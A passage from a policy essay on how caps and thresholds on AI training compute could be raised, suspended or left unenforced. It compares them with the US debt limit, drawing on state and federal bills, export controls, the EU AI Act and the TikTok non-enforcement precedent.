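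California legislators introduced other AI bills on the same day. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package from that day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Such a moratorium bans an activity regardless of how much compute it uses, so legislators could not loosen it by raising a number and would have to end it or let it expire. AB 1 would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and apply to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

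### Federal bills with other ways of changing a number

Every bill introduced in the current Congress lapses when the next one begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the federal bills will have to reintroduce them. The bills are still useful models because they give quite different people the power to change a definition or stop a training run.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. Developers could still train systems of any size, so the number is a threshold for testing rather than a cap. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

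A joint resolution needs the same votes and signature as an ordinary law. If Congress did nothing, the existing threshold would stay. Under the 2011 debt-limit procedure, by contrast, the limit rose unless Congress stopped it. Requiring approval would make it hard for a secretary friendly to large developers to exempt them by raising the threshold, but also hard for a more cautious secretary to lower it. The programme would need a lower threshold as developers learn to do more with less compute.

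The Ban Superintelligence Act would let a cabinet secretary adjust the definition of advanced AI. The bill would prohibit superintelligence rather than training above a fixed amount of compute, so it is not a compute cap in the sense used here. But a narrower definition could let developers go ahead with work that the original one restricted, without a vote in Congress. The President can dismiss a secretary who refuses to narrow it. Opponents could challenge the change in court, but that would take time.

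Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the size of the developer. It would also allow emergency orders suspending training. Such an order could stop a run of any size, but the bill does not cap the size of runs.

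A cap makes a large run illegal until someone changes the rule, while an emergency power leaves it legal until an official decides to stop it. That official has to act quickly, on uncertain evidence, against a company that may have spent billions of dollars. An emergency power is much less likely to be publicly overridden, but mainly because officials can give way by not using it.

A draft federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic circulated in Congress also relies on case-by-case orders. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that it combines a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. A court could halt a model for 45 days, after which the developer could continue unless someone obtained a further order, so this draft does not contain a cap either.

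### Who could change each number

Under several of the compute proposals, a single official might be able to change the cap, whereas changing the debt limit takes hundreds of legislators and a President. The table includes the debt limit for comparison.

| Proposal | Is it a compute cap? | Who could raise or lower the number | Other ways to lift the rule or stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt limit | No, a cap on borrowing | Congress, by a House majority and usually 60 senators, with the President's signature | Congress can suspend it by the same votes |
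| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Yes, at an agreed amount of compute | Member countries, by agreement | A country could withdraw |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement | Yes, at 10^24 FLOP per run, with approval needed from 10^22 | Negotiators or regulators, with no voting rule given | Exemptions for particular uses; the governing body could pause smaller runs |
| AI Futures Project's minimum shares | Yes, about 5% of a company's compute in its example | The government, after measuring capabilities | The government could pause development by setting the customers' share at 100% |
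| SB 27 | Yes, at a percentage still blank | The Legislature, by majority with the governor's signature, or two-thirds for immediate effect; also the state emergency office, every quarter, according to Focal News | The Attorney General could decline to enforce it; Congress could override it |
| AB 1 | No, a threshold at 10^25 FLOP | The Legislature, as for SB 27 | Congress could override it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No, a threshold at 10^26 operations | The Secretary of Energy proposes and Congress approves by joint resolution | Congress could repeal it by ordinary law |
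| Ban Superintelligence Act | No, a ban on superintelligence | A cabinet secretary, by adjusting the definition of advanced AI | Congress could repeal it by ordinary law |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a set of duties that vary with the developer's size | Congress, by ordinary law | An emergency order could suspend training |
| Draft bill tied to Anthropic | No, a line at 10^25 FLOP with a revenue test | Congress, by ordinary law | A court could halt a model for 45 days |

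## What has happened to compute numbers already written into rules

No country or state appears to have enacted a hard cap on training compute yet. Some proposals to ban training above a set amount of compute include exceptions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions exceptions for an international consortium working on AI safety and for developers with strong evidence that a training run is safe.

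Governments have, however, written other compute numbers into rules since 2022. Some are thresholds for reporting or safety duties, and others restrict where companies can sell AI chips. The chip limits, like the thresholds, are only indirect evidence about caps, because they leave American companies free to train whatever they like at home. But both show what officials have done with a compute number once it was in a rule.

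### President Biden's reporting threshold

In his executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

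Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them if they could perform 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 100,000 chips running at 10^15 each. At full speed, a cluster of that size would soon reach the main threshold:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Biden meant these numbers to be provisional. The Commerce Secretary was supposed to replace them with the department's own definitions and update those regularly. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

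President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, just under 15 months after Biden signed it. The reporting duty had applied for less than a year, because Biden had given the department 90 days to impose it. The order was one of 78 orders and memoranda that Trump revoked together. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives reasons for the list as a whole, such as restoring "common sense to the Federal Government", but none about compute.

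The threshold had probably placed little burden on anyone. It was about five times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, in a version dated after the revocation, still reported no known model above it. Congress lifts the debt limit because the Treasury is about to reach it, but Trump revoked the compute threshold before any known model had reached it, along with dozens of his predecessor's policies on other subjects.

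In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an attempt to speed up innovation and improve security. The order set up a voluntary arrangement for some developers to share models with the government before release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The diffusion rule

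The Biden administration's last compute rule came much closer to a hard cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before Biden left office. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, describes the rule as capping compute exports to most countries.

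Under the AI Diffusion Rule, close allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, while China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. More than 120 other countries faced national limits, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomed the repeal. American cloud companies also faced limits on how much of their computing power they could install outside the closest allies. None of these restrictions limited the size of a training run in the United States.

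The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that industry and several American allies had been protesting against the rule.

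A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the caps remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Commerce argued that it had only announced how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO rejected this argument in a May 2026 legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. It concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, because it in effect released every exporter from the new obligations, and that Commerce therefore had to submit it to Congress. Congress has 60 days to disapprove such a rule under special procedures.

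The Bureau did not formally repeal most of the diffusion rule until 19 November 2026, 22 months after the rule took effect. It had sent a replacement to the White House for review in late February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The repeal removed the rule's country limits and its new control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In their place, the Bureau required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many sales to companies headquartered in the United States.

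Some older restrictions applied throughout. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule.

The Treasury obeys the debt limit almost to the dollar until Congress passes a law changing it. Commerce, by contrast, set aside the diffusion rule by telling its own staff to ignore it, and the caps were still in the published regulation in 2026. If only one agency could enforce a compute cap, the published number would be a poor guide to whether the cap was still in effect.

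### Chip limits for China

The oldest compute numbers still in force restrict which chips companies can sell to China. The Bureau released the first set on 7 October 2022 and revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It tightened the controls again in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS. Morrison Foerster says the controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need to develop and use frontier AI. An exporter can apply for a licence to sell a chip above the limits, but until 2026 the Bureau's policy was to presume that it would refuse.

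The rules measure chips by *total processing performance*, or TPP. This is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores:

1,000 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 16,000 TPP

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau loosened the policy and began to consider applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP with memory also below a set speed. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips.

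For each product, a seller's shipments to China and Macau also could not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau, and that limit would rise with American sales without a new government decision.

The easier treatment applied to buyers inside China. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of refusal. The Bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year because it assumed exporters are more likely to apply when they have a chance of success.

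The Bureau said it had to make this change to secure the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". The 2018 law on export controls lets it change such policies immediately, without a vote in Congress or a period for public comment. The publication of a four-page notice ended more than three years of presumed refusal for chips of this class.

Ten months later the Bureau tightened a different part of the controls, the rules on remote access to computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the Bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country. McQue's (2026) NPR report, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*,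 describes one suspected supplier, the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed International.

Under the rule of 19 November 2026, the same one that repealed the diffusion rule, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 of the chips in the example above:

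12,000,000 TPP ÷ 16,000 TPP per chip = 750 chips

Running at full speed, 750 such chips would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations. The Bureau tried to close one loophole by counting data centres together if their operators run them as a single network. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau again cited national security, this time as a reason for more restriction. It also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it, so the officials with formal authority over a compute number may not be the ones who decide what happens to it.

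The chip controls have held up better than the debt limit. They have lasted four years and outlived a change of party in the White House, and the government has tightened them more often than it has loosened them, even though American companies lose sales as a result. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards stricter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". But the January 2026 change shows that officials can keep a limit in place while giving way on the products that sellers most want to export. The controls also had the advantage of being meant to hold back foreign rivals, whereas a cap on domestic training would hold back American companies too.

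### The European Union's threshold

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The threshold is a tenth of Biden's, low enough to cover models that already existed, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

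The European Commission, the EU's executive, can raise or lower the number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have at least three months to object. The change goes ahead unless legislators stop it, as under the 2011 debt-limit procedure, but in the EU either institution can block it alone.

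The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The amendment probably left the 10^25 threshold alone, because those duties depend on what people use a system for, such as screening job applicants, and not on how much compute went into training it. Like many changes to the debt ceiling, the amendment came close to the deadline, taking effect six days before the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

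### California and New York

California's first attempt at a compute threshold failed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to impose safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill also treated a refined version of an existing model as a new model if the refinement took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

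Neither Trump's revocation nor the press release on the diffusion rule had included this objection to using compute as the measure. Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same figure of 10^26. The main difference is that SB 53 requires less of developers. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Newsom probably objected to SB 1047's requirements for companies above the threshold at least as much as to the threshold itself.

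California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California. Illinois legislators passed a bill with the same threshold in 2026, and the draft Great American AI Act uses it too.

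The figure is thus still in use after the end of the executive order that introduced it, probably because legislators borrow definitions from one another and companies prefer one number to several. Nobody has raised it, although keeping it fixed brings more models under the rules. If the compute used for leading models grew fourfold a year, they would pass a threshold set at five times GPT-4's compute about 14 months after GPT-4. Developers can tolerate this because passing the threshold requires only paperwork and some testing.

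California's Legislature would have to pass a new law to change the compute threshold in SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

### Executive and legislative numbers compared

| Compute number | Who set it | How long it has applied | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
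| 10^26 reporting threshold | President Biden, 2023 | Less than a year | Repealed by President Trump's order |
| Country limits on AI chips | Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2025 | Not at all | Never applied, then repealed by regulation |
| Performance limits on chips for China | Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022 | Four years | Kept and tightened, but eased for chips below 21,000 TPP |
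| 12 million TPP for remote access | Bureau of Industry and Security, November 2026 | A few weeks | Kept so far |
| EU's 10^25 threshold | European Parliament and Council, 2024 | 16 months | Apparently kept |
| SB 1047's 10^26 threshold | California Legislature, 2024 | Not at all | Never applied, because of the governor's veto |
| SB 53's 10^26 threshold | California Legislature and governor, 2025 | 11 months | Kept |
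| RAISE Act's 10^26 threshold | New York Legislature and governor, 2025 | Not at all | Due to start in January 2027 |

None of these fits the debt limit's pattern exactly. The closest is the easing for China, where the government allowed sales it had previously refused by default. The EU postponed other duties in its AI Act, but apparently not those attached to the 10^25 threshold.

Numbers set by executive action have fared worse than those set by legislatures. American officials repealed two of the four executive numbers and partly relaxed a third, while no legislature seems to have changed a compute number it enacted. This roughly matches how easily each kind can be changed. Trump needed only a signature to end Biden's threshold, and the Commerce Department needed only a press release to stop applying the diffusion rule, but raising the threshold in SB 53 would take a new law.

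But the comparison rests on very few cases, and one election explains both repeals. The White House changed parties in January 2025, and the new administration removed much of what the old one had done. The laws in California and New York have not faced a similar test, and California is about to replace one Democratic governor with another. The surviving laws also require fairly little of developers, partly because Newsom vetoed the bill that required more. Being in statute might do much less to protect a cap that stopped companies from training the models they wanted, just as it has not kept Congress from repeatedly raising the debt limit.

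These compute numbers are also much newer than the debt limit, which dates from 1917. The oldest one in the table dates from 2022. SB 53 has been in force for about as long as Biden's reporting duty had been when Trump revoked it.

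## Who would want a compute cap raised and how they could do it

A compute cap has no equivalent of the X date, when the Treasury can no longer pay everything it owes because Congress has left the debt limit unchanged. If a compute cap were left unchanged, developers could keep selling the models they already have. They would build some new models later or not at all, losing the revenue from them, and the public would lose whatever those models would have done for medicine, science or ordinary work.

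These losses could be large, but they would build gradually. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, up from $47 billion in May, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The annual rate was therefore growing by about $6 billion a month. If a cap had stopped all of that growth, the company's loss would have been:

loss in month n = n × $6 billion ÷ 12 = n × $0.5 billion

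That comes to $0.5 billion in the first month, $3 billion in the sixth and $6 billion in the twelfth, or $39 billion over the year. The estimate is almost certainly too high, because Anthropic would still have found new customers for its existing models. But even on these figures, no month is much worse than the one before, so an undecided legislator can always wait another month.

### Why there is less pressure to raise it

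In Romer and Rosenthal's model, legislators accept a large increase when the alternative is terrible. Nobody could threaten them with a default if they refused to raise a compute cap. Suppose the cap allows companies to use 5% of their computing power for frontier R&D. A legislator who would prefer 8% would accept anything up to 11%, and one who is happy with 5% would accept no increase.

The filibuster would also work differently for a compute cap. When 41 senators block a debt limit increase, they risk being blamed for a default, and enough of them have always given way in time to prevent one. Blocking an increase in a compute cap would leave the cap where it was.

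A compute cap is probably most vulnerable in the months before it takes effect. Its start date, which would be 1 April 2027 under SB 27, is the closest equivalent to the debt ceiling's X date. Companies would have to cut their R&D immediately on that day, and might have to abandon training runs they had already paid for. Legislators could spare them this by postponing the start, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI systems six days before they were due to apply.

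After that, the disadvantages of leaving the cap unchanged would still grow. A legislator who is content with 5% now may not be in three years if other countries have much better models by then. A compute cap might therefore stay the same for longer than the debt limit usually does, then rise by a large amount at once, though there is no case to check this against.

### Pressures that could replace a deadline

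Rivalry with China is the most likely substitute for the threat of default, which pushes Congress to raise the debt ceiling. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A cap on American companies would not bind Chinese ones, so the US lead would shrink each month the cap was in force. A shrinking lead doesn't set a clear deadline, because people disagree about how large it is, and Trump himself said the country was ahead "by a lot". But if a Chinese company released a model plainly better than any American one, Congress could come under intense pressure to raise the cap within days.

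Even people who want very strict limits would lift them in some circumstances. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI R&D as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing. A President who disliked the pause could announce that the talks had failed. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. On his account, a purely domestic cap would come under heavy pressure before it had reduced the risk that far.

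Spending commitments could create more ordinary deadlines. AI companies order chips and data centres years ahead and expect future models to help pay for them. The sums are so large that one data centre deal between OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia was $145 billion smaller than reported, according to a headline in Kahn's newsletter. A cap would reduce the revenue from those models without changing when payments are due. A developer about to miss a payment would have its own X date, as would its lenders and suppliers.

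The company could instead move chips from development to serving customers, or renegotiate its contracts. Congress could also lend it money without raising the cap.

Share prices would react faster than revenue. Investors sold off $2.5 trillion of technology stocks in the days after the November midterms, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), which attributes the sell-off to the new Congress. A cap that caused a similar fall would alarm people with pensions. But investors would probably sell when the cap first looked likely to pass, so the fall would do more to stop a cap from becoming law than to get an existing one raised.

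On present evidence, military demand looks like the weakest of these pressures. The Pentagon has shown that it will do without a leading developer's models. In September a divided federal appeals court panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Still, a general who testified that the cap had left American forces with worse AI than China's would be hard to ignore. If the armed forces did want larger training runs, Congress could exempt models built for them and leave the cap in place for everyone else, though a developer that had trained a very large model for the Pentagon would soon want to sell it to other customers. Kahn mentions a similar exemption from AI safety rules but thinks it is probably a bad idea.

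### Changing a federal cap through Congress

The obvious way to raise a cap set by federal law is to pass another law that sets a higher one. That takes the same votes as an ordinary debt limit increase, usually including 60 in the Senate. Supporters would have little reason to propose the increase in a separate bill, since they could attach it to the annual defence bill, a spending bill that Congress must pass to avoid a shutdown, or the next debt limit increase. In the last case, a senator who wanted to prevent a default would also have to vote for the higher compute cap. The lack of a deadline therefore only partly protects a compute cap, because its opponents can attach an increase to a bill that has one.

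Reconciliation needs only 51 votes in the Senate, but it probably couldn't raise a compute cap. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its real purpose. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. Letting companies train larger models costs the government nothing directly. It might bring in more tax from their profits, but a senator could easily argue that this was incidental.

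Clever drafting can sometimes get a provision past the rule. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the bill that became their main tax law. Senators recast it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, let it stay. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Someone who wanted to lift a federal compute cap could try to tie the change to federal money in the same way, but it is harder to see how that would work, because the cap would bind companies directly rather than states that depend on federal grants.

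If a federal agency had set the cap by regulation, Congress could cancel it under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Congress would have about 60 days in session to pass a resolution, which senators cannot filibuster and the President must sign. For rules issued late in a session, the period starts again in the next one, so the next Congress and President could easily cancel a cap that an outgoing administration completed in its last months. Congress cancelled only one rule this way before 2017, but 16 in 2017 and 2018.

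This route is much cruder than raising the debt limit because the resolution can only cancel the whole rule. The agency may not then issue another that is substantially the same unless Congress passes a new law. Legislators who thought the cap was slightly too strict would have to choose between keeping it and having none, and most of them might keep it.

Congress could also leave the cap in law but forbid the responsible agency to spend money enforcing it. It did this with efficiency standards for light bulbs, starting in December 2011. The standards remained in force, but for several years a short clause in spending laws, called a rider, barred the Energy Department from spending money to enforce them. A rider on a compute cap would spare legislators a vote for a higher number, much as suspending the debt limit does. The rider would lapse with the spending law, usually after a year, unless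 Congress renewed it.

### Overriding a state cap or leaving a treaty

Federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, so Congress could lift California's cap without setting a national one. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on how companies offer or use them. The Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes about laws that cover both. SB 27 would fairly clearly count as a law on development, because it limits the compute used for R&D.

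The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium in 2025 does not show that senators would protect such a cap. The moratorium covered nearly every kind of state AI law, so a senator could have voted against it to save a law on chatbots without caring about a limit on compute. The draft act is easier to support because it is narrower and would last only three years.

The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without new legislation. In December 2025 the President ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order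 cannot repeal a state law, but the federal government can still sue California, and a judge could suspend the cap during the case. Because the cap is meant to slow the next year or two of AI progress, a suspension of several months could matter as much as losing the case.

A President could probably withdraw the United States from a treaty cap without Congress. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and others sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had needed Congress's approval. Treaties usually require notice of withdrawal, which was six months for the two missile treaties that the United States left in 2002 and 2019. During that time, other countries could object or start preparing larger training runs of their own. If Congress had also written the cap into American law, companies would still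 have to obey it after the withdrawal until Congress repealed it, so a treaty backed by a statute would be harder to override than either one alone.

### How President Trump set aside the TikTok law

All of this assumes that the government enforces a cap as long as it is law. The TikTok case shows that a President can let companies openly break a federal law for a year, even one that Congress passed with votes from both parties and the Supreme Court upheld.

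In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to separate itself from the app's American operation. If it didn't, American companies could no longer offer the app in their stores or host it on their servers. The penalty was $5,000 for each user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a company that kept the whole service running could owe:

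170 million users × $5,000 = $850 billion

The President could extend the deadline once, by 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a legally binding sale was under way. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

*Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes the next few days. Rozenshtein was then a law professor and has since joined Anthropic. President Biden had already left enforcement to his successor. When the law took effect, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, Oracle and Akamai stopped supporting the service, and TikTok shut itself down. Within hours Trump, who would take office the next day, urged the companies to restore it and promised to protect them. Oracle and Akamai did so, relying on that promise.

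On 20 January Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. The order did not qualify as the extension the law allowed, because no sale was under way for him to certify. Four more orders followed. The last, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), is the source for these dates.

| Date of order | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
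| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them. She told them they could keep providing services to TikTok "without incurring any legal liability", as Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* reported. In April she added that the government was irrevocably giving up its claims against them.

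Bondi argued that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with the President's duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the law should not be read to limit his powers in those areas. Rozenshtein (2025) objected in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the law clearly states when a President can delay it. *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct*, on the legal site Executive Functions, warned that the same reasoning would let a President ignore hundreds of other statutes. A President could easily use this reasoning against a compute cap. The main argument for raising a cap is that the cap helps China, so a President could describe almost any refusal to enforce it as foreign policy.

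The promises may not protect the companies forever. Rozenshtein pointed out that courts rarely treat a promise not to enforce a law as binding, and that a later administration would have five years to bring a case. The companies took the risk anyway. If developers expected the government never to collect the fine for breaking a compute cap, raising it would therefore do little to protect the cap.

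The law eventually had some effect. On 22 January 2026, a day before the last delay ran out, TikTok completed a deal that moved its American business into a joint venture. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, together own 45% of the venture. Trump's order put ByteDance's share at less than 20%. It is doubtful whether the deal satisfies the law, which forbids ByteDance to cooperate in running the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. Fortune (2026) reported that ByteDance would license that algorithm to the new company. Trump had decided in September that the plan complied, partly because the new company would control the algorithm and separate "trusted security partners" would retrain and monitor it.

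Getting a court to rule on any of this has been hard. The law also required the Justice Department to investigate violations, but OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026) reports that the department took no public action to do so. In March 2026, two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors Alphabet and Meta sued, saying the delays and the deal had cost them money. The government replied that they had sued too late and that shareholders cannot claim for this kind of loss. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

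Someone who wanted to challenge an illegal training run would have even more trouble. A shareholder can at least point to a share price, but a person who fears what a future model might do has not yet suffered a loss. Trump's September order also claimed that only the Attorney General could enforce the TikTok law, and that states or private parties who tried would encroach on executive power. A compute cap's drafters could reduce this danger by expressly letting states or rival companies sue. SB 27 leaves enforcement to California's Attorney General alone.

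Officials later loosened a second TikTok law by reinterpreting it. Congress had banned the app from government devices in 2022, but in July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the ban covered only versions from companies in which ByteDance has a controlling stake (ChinaTechNews, *DOJ clears TikTok for federal employees as Trump Cabinet joins app*, 2026). The White House budget office withdrew its instructions on the ban the next month (ChinaTechNews, *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer*, 2026). Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the lawyers' reading of the word "owned". A compute cap would also depend on definitions, such as what counts as one training run or as frontier R&D, and government lawyers could narrow them without changing the cap's numerical limit.

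The TikTok law was unusually tempting to set aside, because enforcing it would have taken away an app that 170 million people already used. A compute cap would take nothing away from users of existing models, so a President would win less gratitude for ignoring it. But the effects of ignoring it would be harder to undo. A later administration could start enforcing the TikTok law again and the app would disappear from the stores, whereas a company fined for an illegal training run would still have the model.

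### What officials, companies and lawmakers want

The Trump administration would probably not enforce a strict cap willingly. At the UN in September, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. David Sacks, an investor who used to be Trump's chief adviser on AI, argues that a federal AI regulator would leave developers waiting for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China". He is objecting to an agency that tests models, a much milder measure than a cap. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers to win rules that only it could easily comply with.

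Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones. If a cap worked that way, smaller developers would have a good reason to defend it, whereas no group of companies has ever profited from keeping the debt limit low.

Amodei wants AI progress to slow down, but that doesn't make him a reliable defender of a compute cap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first.

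Amodei instead proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company may use a new model to improve later ones. The government could also block a model's training or release if it posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks Amodei undervalues caps on R&D compute. He estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. If Congress passed a compute cap, some of the executives who now call for slower progress might well ask it to replace the cap with rules like Amodei's.

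Some lawmakers want to go much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in developing the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies endorsed the proposal. The pause would end once the department issued its rules, so a President who disliked it could appoint people to write weak rules quickly, which the sponsors may not intend.

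Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Its chances should improve when Democrats take over in January, but Trump can veto it, and not everyone who worries about AI supports it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives hope to make the ban a priority for the next Democratic presidential candidates.

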